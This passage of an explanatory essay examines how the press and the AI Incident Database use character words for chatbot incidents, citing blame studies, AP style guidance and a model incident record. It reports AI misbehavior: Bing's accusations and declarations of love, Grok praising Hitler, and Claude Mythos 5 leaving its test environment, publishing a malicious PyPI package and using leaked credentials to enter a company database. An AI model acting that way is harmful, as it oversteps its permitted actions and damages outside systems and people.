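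Stronger suggestions of a mind may affect blame more. In the first of three studies in Joo (2024), *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, 180 people read about moral failures based on real cases, such as an AI system that put high-status people first in line for COVID-19 vaccines. On average, they assigned about 8 percent of the responsibility to the AI, 40 percent to the programmers, 35 percent to the company and 17 percent to the government. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of how much of a mind people saw in the AI was associated with about 4 more percentage points of responsibility for the AI and 3 fewer for the company.

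Critics of "going rogue" describe this pattern, but it is a correlation, and the form of the question helped produce it. The shares of blame had to add up to 100, so any extra blame for the AI had to come out of somebody else's share. Joo then ran experiments and concluded that perceiving a mind does increase blame of the AI. In one of them, the AI meant to seem to have a mind was presented as a tall 30-year-old man who had a dog, liked hiking and whose favorite film was *Star Wars*, which is a much stronger cue than a single "unhinged" in a headline.

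### What the AI did, and what the company did

Other researchers keep the style of a story roughly constant and change the events. In a story from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), an AI system hacks bank accounts after a conversation with a user. When the user had told it to hack them, people rated the user's blame at 87 out of 100 and the AI's at 47. When the user had asked only for money and the AI chose the method, they rated the user's blame at 50 and the AI's at 74.

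In a third version, the AI also chose the goal, because it had worked out that money would increase its influence on society. Its blame rating was 73, practically the same as when it had only picked a bad way of following instructions, and the user's was 49. At least in this story, adding a power-seeking motive made little difference once the AI had chosen the crime by itself.

Carro and Lagnado then added the developer to the story. In one version, the developer's tests had shown that the AI could attack banks, and it released the system anyway to beat competitors. In the other, it had skipped the tests. People rated the developer's blame at about 78 in the first version and 82 in the second. Adding the developer lowered the user's ratings but left the AI's largely unchanged. People can evidently blame both a machine and its maker when they rate each on a separate scale. This counts against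 the idea that any blame placed on a chatbot reduces the blame placed on its company by the same amount.

This result leaves open whether companies benefit from the way journalists write, because these readers knew exactly what the developer had done wrong. People can't blame a company for skipping tests if they don't know it did. Another result suggests that blame also depends on which characters are in the story. When the researchers split the AI into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out, the user's blame fell from 50 to 28, although the user had made the same request.

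### Where blame goes when the AI cannot pay

Blaming a machine could also have consequences in court. In American law an AI system cannot be at fault, so a jury that blames one has to reassign that blame to a person or a company. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this reassignment in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* by asking 199 people to act as jurors in cases such as a leaked manuscript and the deletion of business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the AI's user and the AI. The researchers then told them that the AI could not be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

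Among jurors who passed a reading check on both cases, 36 percent initially assigned some fault to the AI. As critics fear, one assigned it 65 percent because it "deleted important business data without checking with anyone first", and placed no separate blame on the company. But another juror reduced the AI's share because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

Three jurors in the manuscript case began with identical answers and then went different ways:

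| | Victim | Company | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, at first | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| One juror: the company takes over the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Another: all shares grow in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% | – |
| Another: the victim and user take more | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

These differences could cost a victim money. Many American courts reduce compensation by the victim's share of fault. A victim who lost $100,000 would receive $90,000 under the first juror's answer and $75,000 under the last juror's. Under a stricter rule, a victim who bears any fault gets nothing.

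Among the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the victim or user took over some of its share in 73 percent. That figure measures misplaced blame only if the company should have absorbed the AI's whole share. If a proportional increase for everyone is fair, the victim or user took on too much in only 27 percent. Nguyen and colleagues show that blaming the machine can hurt people other than its maker. They did not vary the wording, so they do not show that wording leads anyone to blame the machine. They also had no comparison group that never saw the AI as an option, so they could not test whether considering it lowers the company's final share.

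Jurors who saw more of a mind in the AI systems they use every day were hardly more likely to blame the AI in the cases. The correlation with blame was 0.12 for perceived planning and self-control and 0.11 for perceived pleasure and pain, and neither was clearly different from zero. Joo asked about the mind of the AI in the story itself, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict. A person who thinks ChatGPT feels nothing might still be swayed by a vivid account of another chatbot's rage.

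### An experiment on incident stories

None of these studies combines a real incident, character words and a direct measure of blame. Researchers could combine them in a study of reports about Grok's antisemitic posts. Half the readers would see "Grok went berserk" and the other half "Grok posted insults and praised Hitler". Some readers in each group would also learn that xAI had changed the chatbot's instructions shortly before the posts. All readers would then rate separately how much they blame xAI, the users who baited Grok, and Grok itself.

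If the accountability argument is right, "berserk" should lower the blame rating readers give xAI, especially among those who didn't know about the change. If the word instead makes xAI look reckless, the rating should rise. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that knowing what the company did would matter far more than the wording. If ratings varied as much as they did among the students who read about Dr. A.I., reliably detecting a five-point difference between the wordings would take about 330 readers for each.

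Even then, the experiment would measure only one exposure. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* calls for studies that follow people over time, and Hou and colleagues also think effects could accumulate. Researchers could send volunteers a weekly selection of AI news for several months, with character words in one group's stories and plain descriptions in the other's. They could then ask both groups about a new incident, described to everyone in the same words.

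## What should an incident description say instead?

Experiments have not shown that a phrase like "the chatbot went berserk" shifts blame much, but reporters and database editors still have to describe these events accurately. The published advice is clear about which words to avoid but much less helpful to someone describing a chatbot that has threatened a user.

### Newsroom rules

The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, publishes a stylebook that many newsrooms follow. Fortune reported in August 2023 that AP was about to add a chapter on AI. Meir explained in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* that AP advised journalists to avoid language that attributes human characteristics to these systems, and to remember that the people who build them have their own biases and aims.

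According to AP's entry on artificial intelligence, such systems have no thoughts or feelings, but their responses can "give the impression that they do". Incident reports can use similar wording. A reporter who writes that Bing's replies gave an impression of anger describes their tone without claiming that Bing felt angry. AP also lets writers use "hallucination" if they explain that the technology produces false or illogical information. In August 2026 somebody asked AP to ban the word. According to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026), AP seemed open to discussing this but unlikely to change its position yet.

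AP expanded its artificial intelligence chapter in May 2026. Roush (2026), in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry*, lists new entries on "AI agent", "AI slop" and "vibe coding", but these don't help describe a chatbot that seems angry. The same edition's revised entry on "accident" is more relevant. It recommends words like "crash" where possible, "to avoid the implication of blamelessness where negligence may be involved" (quoted in ACES, *AP announces stylebook changes; “healthcare” tops list*, 2026).

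"Crash" describes what happened without assigning blame. "Threatened a user" can do the same for a chatbot. By AP's reasoning, "glitch" and "malfunction" are poor replacements for "unhinged" because they suggest that nobody was at fault. They would have been especially misleading for Grok's antisemitic posts, which appeared after xAI changed the chatbot's instructions.

On September 23, 2026, AP posted a blunter version of its advice on X: "Artificial intelligence systems do not think, feel, want or understand." In *AI Bros Are Having a Meltdown*, Landymore (2026) collected objections from people at AI companies. Alan Rozenshtein of Anthropic doubted that a stylebook should make such confident metaphysical statements. Dean Ball of OpenAI replied that AIs clearly think and understand, and pointed to the mathematical problems they can solve. Ball's evidence applies to only some of AP's verbs.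 Solving a hard problem may be a good reason to say that a system understands mathematics, but not that it is angry.

Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, observed that an AP film review had described the robot Optimus Prime as mourning and loving. People "routinely use mentalistic language without literal commitment", he wrote. He is right about ordinary speech, and filmgoers know that Optimus Prime is fictional, but someone reading the news may not know whether a reporter who calls a chatbot "in love" means it literally.

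Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Can't Really 'Go Rogue'*, an October 2026 advice column by Anika Collier Navaroli, quotes AP on what journalists should do instead, which is to cover a system's function and performance, name its makers and identify the people it might affect. Naming the makers would bring back the company that many headlines leave out. The advice suits a report on a product, but an incident report also needs to describe an event. A reporter could follow all of the advice for Bing without mentioning that it had produced the words "I'm in love with you".

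### No replacement for "angry"

Bender and Inie offer more specific substitutes, such as "output" for "answer", "success condition" for "goal" and "conversation simulator" for "chatbot", and they accept that some of their phrases are clunky. For "hallucination" they suggest "undesirable output". They offer no substitutes for emotion words. An editor could extend "undesirable output" to cover those, but it would apply equally to everything in the right-hand column below.

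| Press description | What the chatbot produced |
|---|---|
| "unhinged" (Bing) | Accusations against a user who had corrected it, then a demand for an apology |
| "a pushy pick-up artist" (Bing) | Repeated declarations of love to a user who kept changing the subject |
| "berserk" (ChatGPT) | Unreadable replies to ordinary questions |
| "Nazi bender" (Grok) | Praise for Hitler and antisemitic insults |
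| "self-loathing" (Gemini) | "I am a disgrace", 86 times in a row |

"Undesirable" also leaves out who did not want the output. An insult from Grok's "unhinged" mode may be what the company and the user intended.

In their guide for the AI Incident Database, Atherton and McGregor set a better standard for labels, which should be broad enough to bring up comparable incidents "without collapsing meaningful distinctions". "Threat", "declaration of love" and "unreadable text" meet this standard, but "undesirable output" is too broad. Bender and Inie object to some of the verbs that such descriptions need, including "say" and "inform", because these verbs present software as a partner in conversation. They also suggest emphasizing that the system is simulating, which helps here. "Output in the style of an angry person" is long, but it distinguishes the quarrel from the gibberish without making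 a claim about feelings.

The database guide has no specific rule for words like "angry", but its rule for the word "agent" could easily cover them. Atherton and McGregor tell editors not to treat a marketing label as evidence of what a system did, and to name the act, such as deleting files or sending messages. In the same way, an incident description should say what a chatbot threatened, not just call it "hostile".

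Another of their rules works against this. To keep a description to about 500 characters, editors should replace a list of examples with a phrase for what they have in common. This may be how a phrase like "self-loathing statements" gets into an otherwise neutral record. "Self-critical statements" is just as short and implies less.

### Which character words are worth keeping?

"Bing threatened a user" is only three characters longer than "Bing turned hostile" and much more informative, so brevity is not a strong reason to describe an action with a character word. It is a better reason when describing tone. "An angry reply" conveys in three words what might otherwise take a long quotation, and it does little harm if the quotation follows.

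Character words can also show how an exchange struck the person who was there. Kevin Roose's comparison of Bing to a "moody, manic-depressive teenager" conveys his impression, which a list of outputs would not. That is a reason to quote him, but not to state the comparison as a fact about Bing.

A stronger argument for character words is that they help people find records. A researcher who wants cases of chatbots courting their users will probably search for "love", and would miss a record that mentioned only undesirable output. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to search for distinctive phrases from a source before they create a new record. But the database keeps the text of its sources, so a reporter's word remains searchable even if the editor's description omits it. In 2024, Paeth and colleagues counted more than 3,000 reports for just over 750 incidents, about four per incident. A search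 for "unhinged" would still return both quarrels and gibberish, so editors would do better to add a plain label like "declaration of love" to every record that fits it.

Human words may also help people anticipate what a system will do. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) describes a dispute that began in August 2026, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Patel wrote of AI "civilizations" and of agents that "felt" time passing. Shevlin was among those who defended human language, and warned of "insufficient anthropomorphism". He argued that people who think of these systems only as tools will expect them to be more passive than they are. His argument supports using words that help people predict behavior, as "shy" did for Hebb's chimpanzees, but it gives little support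 to "unhinged", which doesn't help anyone predict what the chatbot will do next.

Hurley lists three reasons that critics give for dropping human language, and each applies to different uses:

- **It goes beyond the evidence.** This counts against a writer who states as fact that a chatbot was angry or has an angry nature. It does not count against quoting a user who called it angry, or against writing that a reply sounded angry.
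- **It diverts responsibility from companies.** This applies to any sentence that leaves the company out, including the perfectly plain "Grok praised Hitler". Removing a character word does not solve the problem, but adding xAI's change to the instructions does.
- **It encourages people to grant machines a moral standing they have not earned.** This is mainly a reason to avoid words for feelings. "In love" and "self-loathing" suggest a being that can suffer, while "off the rails" suggests a train.

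In *AI needs a new vocabulary*, a November 2026 opinion piece for the trade magazine Editor and Publisher, Davis adds that human terms can exaggerate the threat from AI. "Hostile" and "rogue" are obvious examples. Other character words make an event sound less serious, as when Elon Musk described Grok as "too eager to please".

### "Reckless", with the evidence attached

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue". Anthropic also used a character word, "reckless", for some of their behavior, and defined recklessness as a willingness to take harmful actions in the narrow pursuit of a task.

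The assessment describes the actions in detail. Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, registered an account with a disposable email address, and published three versions of a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package. One of them leaked its credentials, which Mythos 5 used to enter a security company's database. Readers who disagree with the word "reckless" still know what happened. "Rogue" is less accurate, because Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond their assigned exercises.

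Anthropic also tested whether the word described a tendency. Researchers reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to the upload, this time adding signs that the internet was real. In about 88 percent of runs, up from 11 percent, the model noted that its target might be real, but it acted outside the test environment about 45 percent of the time with or without the added signs. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 percent of runs.

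In a simulated exercise modeled on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about how far these rates apply outside a simulation. Even so, "reckless" comes with conditions, rates and a comparison between models, and no one published any of these when people called Bing "hostile".

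The word "reckless" still has problems, because a reckless person usually knows about a risk and ignores it, and it is unclear what Mythos 5 could be said to have known. In its written reasoning, Mythos 5 repeatedly called the internet a simulation. In July Anthropic accepted such statements and explained the attacks by what Claude believed. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed". Anthropic made this mistake even though it has access to the model's internal activity, so a reporter with only a transcript should be very careful about treating "I'm in love with you" as evidence of what a chatbot feels.

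The word "reckless" also draws attention to the model, but Anthropic thinks the incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated from the internet as intended. A fair record would describe both the model's actions and the open internet connection.

### Rewriting one sentence

Suppose a news story contains the sentence "Bing turned hostile and fell in love with a reporter". It combines Roose's conversation with other people's, but reads like an account of only one. It also presents a feeling as an event.

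The format below is an example devised for this reference, and none of the organizations discussed above has adopted it. It separates Roose's conversation from the quarrel about *Avatar: The Way of Water*, the incident that best fits the description "turned hostile". The threats to Marvin von Hagen would need a separate record.

| Entry | Declarations of love | Accusing replies |
|---|---|---|
| System and date | Microsoft's Bing chatbot, in limited testing, February 14, 2023 | The same chatbot, about February 12, 2023 |
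| Quoted output | "I'm in love with you"; "I just want to love you and be loved by you" | "You are wasting my time and yours" |
| Conditions | Roose had asked about its feelings and "shadow self", written that he liked and trusted it, and asked for a secret | A user asked when a film was showing and objected when Bing replied that it was not out yet |
| Length | Two hours, with the first declaration after about an hour and others during much of the second | Unknown, but the error was in Bing's first answer |
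| Frequency | Rate unknown | Rate unknown, though other testers also reported argumentative replies |
| Whose word? | "In love" is from the chatbot's output; "fell in love" is the news writer's phrase | "Unhinged" is from testers; "turned hostile" is the news writer's phrase |
| Effect on the user | Deep unease, according to the headline of Roose's column | Unknown |
| Cause | Not established; Microsoft blamed long sessions and the model's reflection of users' tone | Not established; a long session cannot explain an error in the first answer |
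| Feelings | No claim | No claim |

An editor could turn the middle column into a description of the length that Atherton and McGregor recommend:

> On February 14, 2023, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose tested Microsoft's Bing chatbot for two hours. After he asked about its feelings and asked for a secret, its output included "I'm in love with you". Its replies returned to that theme for much of the next hour, although he changed the subject. Roose said the exchange unsettled him. Microsoft attributed such replies to long sessions and to the model reflecting users' tone, and later limited sessions to five turns.

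Readers can check most of this against the transcript, and nobody could conclude from it that Roose also received the accusing replies. Researchers can use the conditions to look for similar cases, such as other long conversations in which a user asked a chatbot about its feelings. The unknown entries show what is still worth finding out, including whether the quarrel belongs in the database at all. Atherton and McGregor count an offensive reply as an incident only if some further harm followed, and the known facts make the quarrel sound less serious than "turned hostile" did.

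The rewrite is about nine times as long as the original sentence, so it is too long for a headline. "Bing chatbot tells columnist 'I'm in love with you'" would work, and it quotes the strangest part of the story. The description is also rather flat. "Returned to the theme" understates an hour of unwanted declarations, which is a good reason to add Roose's comparison to a teenager, attributed to him.

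"No claim" about feelings means only that the question of whether the chatbot has them is left open. AP would go further and deny that Bing had any. An incident record doesn't need that denial, because people can use it to protect users or trace faults without settling the question.

Most incidents are harder to record than this one because reporters often have only a screenshot, so many of the entries would be unknown. Quotations can also mislead, even without character words. Roose's transcript contains both "I want to be alive" and "this is not the real me", and an editor could make the conversation look alarming or harmless by quoting only one of them. A link to the full transcript, where one exists, lets readers judge the choice of quotations.
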